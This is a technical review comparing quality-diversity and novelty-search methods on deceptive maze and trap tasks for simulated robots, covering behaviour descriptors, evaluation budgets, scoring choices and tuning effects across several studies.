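Too little training is unlikely to explain why TD3 got stuck in Ant-Maze. TD3 updates its critic after every step, so its budget of a billion steps allowed about 170 times as many critic updates as the PGA methods made. Coiffard and colleagues stopped any TD3 run that had not finished within 72 hours, but the scores cluster tightly at the dead end, which suggests that TD3 was trapped there.

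Given the spread between runs, the learned descriptors did about as well as position in this maze.

The paper's largest gain over the best hand-chosen descriptor, 34%, comes from Walker, a two-legged robot with no obstacle in front of it. The difference is significant, but scores vary widely between runs. The middle half of the PGA-AURORA-XCon scores spans 2,813 points, more than half the median. On HalfCheetah, the gain is only 3.5% but much more consistent.

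JEDi, short for "quality with just enough diversity", shows that a search with a good descriptor can still get trapped. It describes behaviour in the mazes by position, as PGA-MAP-Elites does, but it also fits a statistical model of how return varies across the behaviour space and concentrates on the regions that look promising. In Kheperax, it either found the goal quickly or never escaped the trap. A plausible reason is that regions near a dead end look promising under such a model, so choosing where to search this way reintroduces the deception that the descriptor was meant to avoid.

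Coiffard and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. The triplet loss improved on PGA-AURORA for both walking robots but did not help in the mazes, and in Kheperax plain AURORA reached the goal with fewer evaluations than it did with the triplet loss. This makes sense because a robot in a dead end and a robot halfway along the correct route can be equally far from the goal. The triplet loss treats them as similar, but escaping the trap depends on keeping them apart. Extinction, by contrast, significantly reduced the evaluations that AURORA needed in Kheperax but made little difference to the walking robots.

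### What the random-feature control suggests

To test whether a learned descriptor succeeds only because any descriptor would, Coiffard and colleagues gave MAP-Elites a random one. It consisted of the values of two sensor readings, chosen at random at the start of each run and recorded at random moments in each episode.

Both versions of AURORA beat the random descriptor on Walker, HalfCheetah and Kheperax, but did not significantly beat it in Ant-Maze. The hand-chosen position descriptor did only modestly better than the random one in Ant-Maze, although the random descriptor took longer to reach high scores and its results varied a great deal between runs.

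The ant's 29 inputs appear to include its x and y coordinates, so two different inputs chosen at random will include at least one coordinate about 14% of the time, or in roughly three runs out of 20. That is too few to explain a generally good result. It seems more likely that the archive and the policy gradients can get an ant through this maze fairly often with almost any descriptor.

Ant-Maze is also a limited test of AURORA because, although nobody specified that position mattered, the recordings given to the encoder included those coordinates. Kheperax is a cleaner test because its recordings contain only five readings per moment, which matches the number of lasers and bumpers. AURORA still solved that maze within 500,000 evaluations. It needed about 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites with position, and AURORA-XCon needed about three times as many. Both needed fewer than MAP-Elites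 with average laser readings, probably because averaging loses the order in which the robot passed different walls, which a recording preserves.

### Describing everything a policy does

Another way to avoid choosing a descriptor is to include everything. In reinforcement learning theory, the *occupancy measure* of a policy gives the share of time it spends in each combination of state s and action a. For episodes of N steps,

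x(s, a) = E[ (1/N) · number of steps with state s and action a ]

This leaves out the order of events but still identifies the policy. For every state s that the policy visits, dividing x(s, a) by the total for s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there.

Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, turned this into a descriptor. They divided the space of states and actions into 501 regions and recorded the share of an episode that a policy spent in each. With only four regions along a corridor, for example, a robot that spent a fifth of its time in the first, a fifth in the second and the rest in the third would have the descriptor (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0). A grid over 501 dimensions would be far too large to use, so they spread 1,001 reference points through the space of descriptors, each with its own cell, and assigned each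 policy to the cell of the point nearest its descriptor.

This descriptor was compared with four alternatives on the QDax tasks. Every version used MAP-Elites with policy gradients, and PPO, which has no archive, served as a baseline. The table shows how many of ten runs solved each task.

| Descriptor | Point-Maze | Ant-Maze | Ant-Trap | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen (position, or foot contact for Walker) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
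| Occupancy measure | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten snapshots of the state | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| AURORA | 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Random cell | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| PPO, no archive | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The "random cell" version ignores behaviour. It assigns each new policy to a random cell, where it competes with any policy already there. This version still got past the trap in all ten Ant-Trap runs. A policy that has started to turn aside can survive for a while if it lands in an empty cell or one holding a weak policy, and the detour is short. The experiment gives no evidence that the descriptor affects whether the ant escapes on this task, although the position, occupancy and snapshot versions reached significantly higher returns than the random one.

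Point-Maze gives the opposite result. Its route requires a longer detour, and random cells preserved the right policies by chance in only two of ten runs, while position and the occupancy measure succeeded every time. Ant-Maze lies in between, with position solving it in nine runs and random cells in five, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

PPO succeeded four times in Ant-Maze because the ant had learned to jump over the wall, so these successes are not evidence of exploration. When Feiden and Garcke put a second barrier on top of the wall, PPO consistently got stuck.

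Position may also contribute less to the occupancy descriptor's success in Ant-Maze than it seems to. Feiden and Garcke used tanh to squash each sensor reading to between −1 and 1, which turns 3 into 0.995 and 35 into 1.000. The maze is 45 units across, so unless the coordinates were scaled beforehand, most places in it would have nearly the same descriptor values. In Point-Maze, where the coordinates are small, the squashing would do little harm.

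None of Feiden and Garcke's AURORA runs solved Ant-Maze, but their results are closer to those of Coiffard and colleagues than this success rate suggests. Feiden and Garcke counted a run as solved if the ant finished within 4 units of the goal, and their best AURORA run scored −4.0. Coiffard and colleagues' median PGA-AURORA run scored −4.52, so it would have failed the same test. Feiden and Garcke's runs were also shorter, at about 250,000 evaluations, and they suggest that AURORA needed more time or tuning.

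### Why longer descriptions can mislead

Including more information has drawbacks. Feiden and Garcke took only ten snapshots per episode because additional snapshots quickly left cells empty and eventually lowered performance. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain a related problem they call distortion, in which most solutions may map to one small part of the behaviour space. With more dimensions, there is far more space for them to miss.

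In a mathematical benchmark with ten descriptor dimensions and 10,000 cells, the 540 solutions that CMA-MAE sampled per round eventually landed in only about 30 different cells. CMA-MAE is a QD method that adapts its search to whatever improves the archive, but it treats solutions in the same cell as equally new, so it gets no information about which direction leads to unexplored behaviour. The study that reported this result proposes replacing the cells with a neural network that estimates how well the search has covered each point, which gives the search a smooth slope to follow. The experiments covered benchmarks and image generation, but the method also has an obvious use in mazes, where a robot may need many small changes before it reaches the next cell.

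Another remedy is to compress the occupancy measure. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) passes each state and action through a set of cosine functions with random frequencies and averages the results over an episode. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two policies' averages approximates a standard distance between their occupancy measures. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which the stored policies differ most and uses them as the descriptor, repeating this step as the archive grows.

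AutoQD had the highest QD score on each of six ordinary control tasks, with three seeds per task. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis calculated that score on a grid of hand-chosen descriptors, so AutoQD beat even the method that searched with those descriptors. On the ant task, it scored about twice as high as that method.

None of the six tasks has a built-in trap, however, so a high QD score on them may not carry over to tasks that do. In their earlier maze study, Feiden and Garcke found that the score poorly predicted whether a method would solve a maze. Traps could be a particular problem for AutoQD because it gives policies with higher returns more weight when it chooses the descriptor. Early in a trap task, those are the policies pressed against the wall, so the descriptor may capture the differences between them and miss the difference between staying in the trap and leaving it.

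### Comparing a whole population at once

Novelty search rates a policy by its average distance to its neighbours. In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) object that a group of policies can have large average distances and still contain near-copies. Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), instead scores the group as a whole.

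The descriptor in DvD is a list of the actions a policy would take in 20 states, drawn at random from recent experience. It needs no knowledge of the task. DvD converts the distance between two descriptors x₁ and x₂ into a similarity

k = exp( −‖x₁ − x₂‖² / 2l² )

which is 1 for identical policies and approaches 0 for very different ones. The length l sets the scale. The similarities between all pairs form a matrix, and its determinant is the diversity of the group.

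For two policies, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and k elsewhere, so the determinant is 1 − k². With l = 1, diversity is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Beyond that, moving the policies farther apart adds almost no diversity, so they can be optimised for reward.

An example with three policies shows how the determinant differs from the average distance between pairs. If the policies lie on a line at 0, 0 and 3, two are identical and the average distance is 2. Moving one of the identical policies to 1.5 spaces the three evenly and raises the determinant from 0 to 0.79, but the average distance is still 2.

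DvD adds λ times the determinant to the sum of the returns. Because the determinant can't exceed 1, diversity can add at most λ to the objective. Parker-Holder and colleagues use this to prove that, in a finite problem with enough distinct optimal policies, a group of different policies that are all optimal maximises the objective if λ is small enough. The proof does not show that a search starting inside a trap will reach that maximum.

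In the ES version, DvD perturbs all the policies together and updates policy j by

θⱼ ← θⱼ + (α/nσ) · Σ [ (1 − λ) · Rᵢⱼ + λ · Dᵢ ] · εᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the return of that policy's i-th noisy copy and Dᵢ is the diversity of the group made up of every policy's i-th copy. This is a coupled search. Before each update, DvD sets λ to either 0 or 0.5, and it tends to choose the value that has more often led to higher returns.

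### DvD on deceptive tasks

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested DvD on a point that has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A policy that heads straight for the goal and stops at the wall scores about −800, while one that has learned the detour scores more than −600. DvD trained five policies and solved the task with all ten seeds, but plain ES and NSR-ES did not get past the wall.

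The ES runs also trained a population of policies on a comparable budget, but optimised them for reward alone. Conti and colleagues' humanoid experiment lacked this control. On this task, training more policies did not help unless the search also encouraged them to differ.

The failure of NSR-ES is harder to interpret. As Parker-Holder and colleagues describe it, NSR-ES scores novelty by comparing a policy with the current population, whereas Conti and colleagues compared it with an archive of past behaviour. Without the archive, policies can swap behaviours or return to a dead end they have already tried. The experiment therefore shows that DvD makes better use of an action-based descriptor than this version of NSR-ES, but not that determinants are better than an archive.

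Varied actions take a point agent to new places much more readily than they take an ant there, so an action-based descriptor may separate an ant's gaits better than its routes. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not test DvD on an ant or humanoid task with an enclosure.

DvD was tested on two walking tasks where standing still is a local optimum because the robot earns a bonus for staying upright. On Walker2d, where that optimum is worth about 1,000, DvD did better than ES, with a median of about 1,900. On the standard humanoid task, standing still for a full episode earns 5,000. Five policies trained there for one million steps with a TD3 version of DvD were compared with five TD3 policies that had no diversity term. The median best score over seven seeds was 6,091 with the diversity term and 5,654 without it, while a single TD3 policy reached 5,727. The gain is statistically significant but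 modest, and all three medians are above the 5,000 earned by standing still.

### Policies whose small changes behave differently

Quality Evolvability ES, which Katona and colleagues tested on the deceptive ant and humanoid, searches for a single set of parameters whose noisy copies behave in varied ways and also earn high returns. It keeps neither an archive nor a group of separately trained policies. The idea is that if small changes to the parameters make the robot walk in different directions, some of those changes may lead it out of a trap.

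An ordinary ES already runs thousands of noisy copies per update, so measuring their variety costs almost nothing extra. For each copy, the method calculates the squared distance between its behaviour and the average behaviour of all the copies:

Eᵢ = ‖b(θ + σεᵢ) − b̄‖²

The average of the Eᵢ values is the variance of the copies' behaviour. The method then ranks the copies on return and Eᵢ together. The top group contains every copy that no other copy matches or beats on both measures. The method removes that group and repeats the comparison to find the next one. Within a group, copies with an unusual balance of return and variety rank higher. The ranks replace the returns in the usual ES update, so the method doesn't need a hand-chosen weight for diversity.

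Katona and colleagues used final position as the descriptor and ran each method at least ten times per task, with 10,000 copies per update. Plain ES never escaped the trap, while Quality Evolvability ES escaped in every ant run and most humanoid runs. These results are among the clearest for a method without an archive, but they do not resolve the objection about position.

In a separate test, the network received one of eight directions at the start of each episode and had to make the robot walk that way. Variety alone doesn't help here, because a robot that wanders in all directions earns nothing on average. Quality Evolvability ES did slightly better than ES with the ant and made some progress with the humanoid, whereas ES failed to learn to make the humanoid walk and turn at the same time.

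Katona and colleagues expect Quality Evolvability ES to fail in a large enough trap. Suppose half of the copies fall at the start and half reach a wall 5 metres ahead. Each is then 2.5 metres from the average position, so the variance is 6.25 square metres although no copy has left the enclosure. A deeper enclosure allows even more variety. Novelty search would reward reaching either place less as its archive filled up, but Quality Evolvability ES has no memory, so the incentive to leave does not grow with time.

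*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* pursues the same property by searching over the inputs to a pretrained model. It first trains a large model on recordings of an agent's movements, without any reward. The model turns a list of 50 numbers, called a latent code, into a policy. MAP-Elites or a similar method then searches over these codes while the model's weights stay fixed. Randomly changing a code tends to produce another coherent behaviour, which randomly changing a large network's weights rarely does.

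The study compared this approach with five methods that search over network weights, using five seeds and 200,000 evaluations per run. All five scored close to zero in the sparse and deceptive settings, including an ant maze from another benchmark collection, while the new approach found varied, successful policies. One of the five started from a policy trained on the same recordings, and another learned a compressed search space from its own archive, so neither prior data nor a smaller search space was enough alone. All the methods on a given task filled the same kind of grid, so a suitable descriptor is of little use if the search rarely produces a policy worth storing.

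The objection about hints also applies, in a different form, to the pretrained model. For the ant, it was trained on recordings of random policies in the same maze, so it had data from the maze before the search began, whereas TD3 starts with no data in Ant-Trap or Ant-Maze.

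## How budgets, scoring and task versions change the results

The same method can fail a task in one study and solve it in another. In Point-Maze, Pierrot and colleagues report a median score of −126 for PGA-MAP-Elites, which means the point never reached the exit. Lim, Flageat and Cully report −24 for the same method in *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients*, which is close to the best possible score.

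Most of the gap probably comes from the budget. Pierrot and colleagues stopped after 1 million simulation steps, or about 5,000 episodes. Lim and colleagues allowed 1 million episodes of up to 250 steps each, so their budget was up to 250 times larger. They ran 512 policies per round, so 1 million steps would cover only about eight rounds.

A third study supports this explanation. Chalumeau and colleagues compared PGA-MAP-Elites with skill-discovery methods, running it for two hours per task, or about 180 million steps on average, and it scored −23 in Point-Maze. They used larger networks than Lim and colleagues, so network size is not the obstacle. Plain MAP-Elites, which uses no gradients, scored about −25 in both of the longer studies, so a better-tuned gradient can't be the main reason either.

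The studies also differ in implementation and grid size. The later two both used the QDax code, with archives of 2,500 and 1,024 cells. Pierrot and colleagues say that QD-PG's grids usually had a third as many cells as those of PGA-MAP-Elites, which suggests that PGA-MAP-Elites had about 75 cells in Point-Maze. A coarser grid discards more stepping stones. The share of the gap due to these two differences is unknown because nobody seems to have published a run of the original code for 250 million steps.

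The longer runs narrow what the original result shows, because random parameter changes also lead to the exit eventually. QD-PG found it within 1 million steps, so its diversity gradient does need much less data. Pierrot and colleagues took the original result as confirmation that random changes work poorly in a large parameter space. Chalumeau and colleagues mention the step limit in the text of their benchmark paper, but their summary table marks this type of method as failing in Point-Maze without that qualification.

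### Testing policies in a learned model first

Lim and colleagues were trying to reduce the number of episodes that MAP-Elites needs. Their method, GDA-QD (Gradient and Dynamics Aware QD), learns a model of the task's dynamics. Four neural networks each predict the next state from the current state and action, together with the uncertainty of the prediction. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the archive, make random changes to policies in the copy, and run the new policies in the learned model instead of the simulator. Store them in the copied archive by the usual rule. Continue until 512 policies have won a place, or for at most 100 iterations.
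2. Take a batch of these policies. Improve 10% of them with a return gradient from a critic, which learns in the same way as TD3's, and leave the other 90% unchanged.
3. Run the batch in the simulator and store the policies that win a place in the real archive.
4. Train the critic on the recorded steps and, every 25 rounds, retrain the model.

Most random changes to a large network are useless, and the learned model can reject many of them without using the simulator. It learns only from policies that skipped the gradient update. When Lim and colleagues instead trained it only on data from gradient-updated policies, performance dropped sharply, probably because those policies behave too much alike.

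The comparison covers 13 methods over 15 runs each, with 1 million episodes for Point-Maze and Ant-Trap and 4 million for Ant-Maze. DA-QD-ext is GDA-QD without the gradient. SMERL trains distinguishable skills, as DIAYN does, but rewards them for being different only when their return is already high. The table gives the median of the runs' best scores and, for Ant-Trap, the share of archive cells filled.

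| Method | Point-Maze | Ant-Trap | Ant-Trap cells filled | Ant-Maze (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −126.4 | 189.5 | – | 1.05 |
| SAC | −126.2 | 204.7 | – | 1.06 |
| ES | −126.9 | 201.0 | 3% | 0.97 |
| DIAYN | −68.0 | −6.2 | – | 0.20 |
| SMERL | −38.3 | 171.8 | – | 1.06 |
| NS-ES | −147.8 | −13.1 | 29% | 1.23 |
| NSR-ES | −126.9 | 196.3 | 6% | 1.02 |
| NSRA-ES | −126.9 | 170.4 | 29% | 1.30 |
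| ME-ES | −62.1 | 157.4 | 22% | 1.15 |
| MAP-Elites | −25.4 | 218.8 | 43% | 1.29 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | −24.1 | 274.5 | 47% | 1.48 |
| DA-QD-ext | −24.8 | 196.7 | 51% | 1.51 |
| GDA-QD | −24.2 | 342.2 | 72% | 1.87 |

GDA-QD had the highest score on both ant tasks. In Ant-Trap, DA-QD-ext filled more cells than PGA-MAP-Elites, but its best return was lower than that of plain MAP-Elites. The learned model therefore seems to help mainly with reaching new places, and the gradient with running well. Lim and colleagues report that GDA-QD's QD score, which is a total over the whole archive, was about 1.5 times that of the baseline QD methods. Its best return in Ant-Trap was 25% higher than that of PGA-MAP-Elites.

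These Ant-Trap scores are on another scale, because an episode lasts 200 steps instead of 1,000. Short episodes also shrink the reward for escaping. Suppose an ant walks 0.05 metres per step, the back wall is 5 metres ahead, and the detour costs 2 metres of forward progress. After 200 steps, an ant that goes around the wall has moved 8 metres forward, 1.6 times as far as one trapped behind it. After 1,000 steps, it has moved 48 metres, almost ten times as far. A slightly higher score in the short version is therefore weak evidence of an escape, and the share of cells filled is a useful second check.

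In Ant-Maze, Lim and colleagues divided the return by the final distance the ant had travelled, because the plain sum of rewards can rank a trapped ant above one that solves the maze. Suppose the goal is 35 units from the start and an episode lasts 500 steps. One ant takes 100 steps to reach a dead end 16 units from the goal and stays there, for a total penalty of about 8,950. Another spends 400 steps on the detour, at an average of 35 units from the goal, and the last 100 steps at the goal, for a total penalty of 14,000.

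### What counts as one evaluation

All four evolution strategies with a novelty term scored below plain ES in Ant-Trap, although Conti and colleagues and Colas and colleagues had found that several of them escape from traps. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count evaluations. Lim and colleagues count every noisy copy of a policy as one evaluation. With 10,000 copies per update, as in the earlier studies, a budget of 1 million episodes would allow only 100 updates, compared with the 800 that Conti and colleagues allowed. ME-ES, which makes ten updates each time it picks a stored policy, would pick only about ten times. Lim and colleagues say an update takes hundreds or thousands of copies, and their NSRA-ES run passed 400 generations, so they probably used fewer copies per update, which made each update less accurate.

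Counting updates instead of episodes would favour the ES. If MAP-Elites and an ES with 10,000 copies per update both get 800 updates, MAP-Elites runs about 410,000 episodes, at 512 per update, while the ES runs 8 million. If both get 1 million episodes, MAP-Elites gets about 1,950 updates and the ES gets 100. Counting episodes makes sense when simulation takes a lot of compute. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, researchers who use ES usually compare methods by time or number of generations, because the noisy copies can run in parallel.

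Lim and colleagues found that in Ant-Trap, NSRA-ES reached the end of the trap after about 300 generations and then shifted its weight from reward to novelty. From about generation 400 it used novelty alone. The weight on reward did not recover, because an ant that has just found its way round the trap needs more training before it can match the best return so far.

With a much larger budget, *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* found nearly the opposite ranking. Its method, MEMES, runs 32 evolution strategies at once, some maximising return and the others novelty. Each strategy uses 512 noisy copies of its policy per update, and restarts from a random policy in the archive when its updates stop adding anything to the archive. In Ant-Trap, the strategies maximising return ran for 388 generations on average before restarting and those maximising novelty ran for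 270, whereas ME-ES always stops after ten.

MEMES was the only method in that study to escape the trap. It ran 10,000 generations of 16,384 episodes each, or about 164 million episodes. PGA-MAP-Elites, which failed, ran only 1 million if it used its original batch size of 100. But the number of episodes can't fully explain the difference, because two versions of MAP-Elites also ran 16,384 episodes per generation and did not solve the task.

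Random variation in the starting state and dynamics of this version of Ant-Trap may be part of the explanation. PGA-MAP-Elites got past the trap in Pierrot and colleagues' experiment and in all ten of Feiden and Garcke's runs with position as the descriptor. NSRA-ES also failed in the noisy Ant-Trap, although it had escaped the humanoid's enclosure within 800 generations. Those two experiments used different robots, simulators and scoring, and none of the studies separates the effects of these differences.

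### Lucky episodes and the best of thousands

In a noisy task, a policy can win its cell through one lucky episode. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (Flageat, Allard and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by running every stored policy 50 more times after each search and rebuilding the archive from the average results. On a task that rewards an ant for saving energy and records where it finishes, MAP-Elites lost up to 80% of both its filled cells and its QD score. Random search found few policies, but their results were more reproducible because it has no mechanism that favours lucky ones.

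Luck is especially likely to inflate the best score in an archive. Suppose 2,500 stored policies all have a true average return of 200, and single-episode returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10. If each policy is tested once, the best recorded score will be about 235, whereas a single policy tested once would score 200 on average.

That illusory gain of 35 points is about twice MAP-Elites' lead over ES on Lim and colleagues' Ant-Trap, but less than a quarter of GDA-QD's lead over TD3 there. The noise level in this example is an assumption. Lim and colleagues also reduced the imbalance by giving TD3 and the other single-policy methods as many simulation steps as the archive methods and scoring each by its best result at any point in training.

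A better remedy is to choose the best policy from one set of episodes and report its average return over a fresh set, as Conti and colleagues did. The MEMES evaluation is more thorough and re-runs every stored policy 512 times. The corrected best return is the most important measure for a trap task, but even after these re-runs it depends on a single policy, and Flageat and colleagues found that it varied more than the other corrected measures.

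Medians of only a few runs can also mislead. Pierrot and colleagues report medians of five runs, as do both papers by Chalumeau and colleagues. If a method escapes in 30% of runs, there is a 16% chance that at least three of five escape, which makes the method look reliable. With 15 runs, the chance that most escape is 5%. More often, most runs fail and the median doesn't show that the method sometimes works.

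### Quality-diversity against skill discovery

Chalumeau and colleagues compared four QD methods with four reinforcement learning methods that train a set of distinct skills. The reinforcement learning methods build on DIAYN and DADS. DADS rewards a skill if its movements are predictable once the skill is known and differ from those of other skills. "DIAYN + reward" and "DADS + reward" add the bonus for distinct skills to the task reward, while the two SMERL versions add it only in high-return episodes. Every method had two hours on the same type of GPU and five runs per task. The table shows median best returns on the deceptive tasks and the average number of steps across all the study's tasks.

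| Method | Steps | Point-Maze | Ant-Trap | Ant-Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN + reward | 10 million | −45 | 942 | −8,130 |
| DADS + reward | 8.5 million | −81 | 1,280 | −7,810 |
| SMERL with DIAYN | 10 million | −40 | 449 | −7,880 |
| SMERL with DADS | 8.5 million | −81 | 448 | −7,620 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.6 billion | −25 | 381 | −10,100 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 180 million | −23 | 977 | −9,320 |
| AURORA | 1.2 billion | −23.5 | 405 | −11,000 |
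| PGA-AURORA | 110 million | −63 | 472 | −9,270 |

The QD methods did best in Point-Maze, where three of the four found a good route. In Ant-Trap, DADS + reward had the highest median, but its standard deviation was 410, so its lead over PGA-MAP-Elites is uncertain. Both methods that simply add the task and diversity rewards got around the trap, while QD-PG's summed version did not. Summing can therefore work in Ant-Trap, at least with a suitable weight and a diversity bonus based on the ant's position.

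Neither SMERL method escaped the trap, perhaps because of how SMERL sets its threshold. Chalumeau and colleagues first trained SAC on the task, then gave the diversity bonus only to episodes within 10% of SAC's return. If SAC was stuck in the trap, as it was in the other studies, an ant that starts a detour gets too low a return to qualify, so the bonus rewards variety only among ants that do about as well as a trapped one.

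The Ant-Maze column doesn't measure exploration, because all four skill-discovery methods learned to jump over a wall and reach the goal without solving the maze. This earned them higher returns than the QD methods. Chalumeau and colleagues say that a pure reward-maximising method did not find this shortcut, but in Feiden and Garcke's experiments PPO found a jump in four of ten runs.

The QD methods had higher QD scores and filled more cells on every task except one, which had no trap. But this comparison favours them because the skill-discovery methods had no archive of their own. Chalumeau and colleagues built one by testing each method's five skills every 100,000 training steps. If these are simulation steps, a run of 10 million steps would produce only about 500 candidates for 1,024 cells, whereas MAP-Elites runs well over a million policies in the same two hours.

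The time limit also affects the ranking. MAP-Elites ran almost 190 times as many steps as DADS + reward in the same time, because random changes need no gradient calculations and the GPU can simulate many ants at once. Chalumeau and colleagues defend using equal time by arguing that simulated steps take little compute and developers can transfer the trained policy to a real robot afterwards. Flageat and colleagues also recommend reporting results against time. However, running MAP-Elites' 1.6 billion steps on a physical robot would be impossible.

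Methods that use the same number of environment steps can also need different amounts of computation. GDA-QD may run 100 iterations in its learned model before each real batch, and its episode count excludes these, so the claim that it matches the QD baselines with a fifth of the samples does not cover computing time. In Ant-Maze, QD-PG used over 200 times fewer steps than the evolution strategies that succeeded, but only about 100 times less processor time.

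### How much tuning each method received

Chalumeau and colleagues suspected that one of the best results for DADS + reward came from lucky settings. They tested nine combinations of settings for it and nine for MAP-Elites, with five runs of each, on the task without a trap where DADS + reward had done best and on three ordinary running tasks. MAP-Elites had the higher median QD score on all four. On the ordinary ant task, MAP-Elites' scores varied more with the settings, but its worst combination still beat the best one for DADS + reward.

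They conclude that QD methods are less sensitive to their settings, but they tested only one method from each family, used a score that favours archives, and included none of the deceptive tasks. In the main comparison, they set the weight of the diversity bonus separately for Ant-Maze and for the task where DADS did best. They also increased the number of gradient steps per update in PGA-MAP-Elites from 10 to 100 because this worked better, so they tuned both families to some extent.

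GDA-QD's results have a similar weakness. Lim and colleagues compared different shares of gradient-updated policies for GDA-QD on Ant-Trap, with three runs each, and 10% did best. PGA-MAP-Elites kept its standard 50%. GDA-QD's lead of 68 points may therefore include some benefit from tuning on the test task.

### What recent studies have repeated

Reward-following methods have still got trapped in experiments with different code and larger budgets. In 2025, TD3 got trapped in Coiffard and colleagues' Ant-Maze runs, as did PPO in Feiden and Garcke's Point-Maze and Ant-Trap runs.

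MAP-Elites, a QD method, solved Coiffard and colleagues' wheeled-robot maze within 200,000 evaluations. In *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, which allowed about 80,000 evaluations, it succeeded in only seven of 60 maze runs. The smaller budget may explain part of the lower success rate, but the mazes and networks also differed.

A small budget is a less convincing explanation for the failures in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, from September 2026. PGA-MAP-Elites failed in that paper's ant maze with 200,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 200 million steps, twice what Pierrot and colleagues allowed for their Ant-Maze. The paper's maze comes from another benchmark collection, and some of its tasks have sparse rewards, so it may be harder. The budget also excludes the recordings and pretraining used by the study's own method.

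That study does include a controlled comparison of two methods for searching the same pretrained model's inputs. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that follows return alone, and CMA-ME adds an archive of different behaviours. CMA-ME found a higher best return and a wider variety of behaviours. The pretrained model can't account for the difference because both methods searched the same space.

*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) tests newer policy optimisers in four ant mazes, with ten runs per method and the same number of simulation steps for each. The rewards are sparse rather than deceptive, and every method also receives a novelty bonus, so the results don't show whether a better optimiser could escape a trap by following the reward alone.

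No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the humanoid trap with current optimisers. The evidence that greedy methods fail on that task still comes mainly from tests of evolution strategies between 2017 and 2021.
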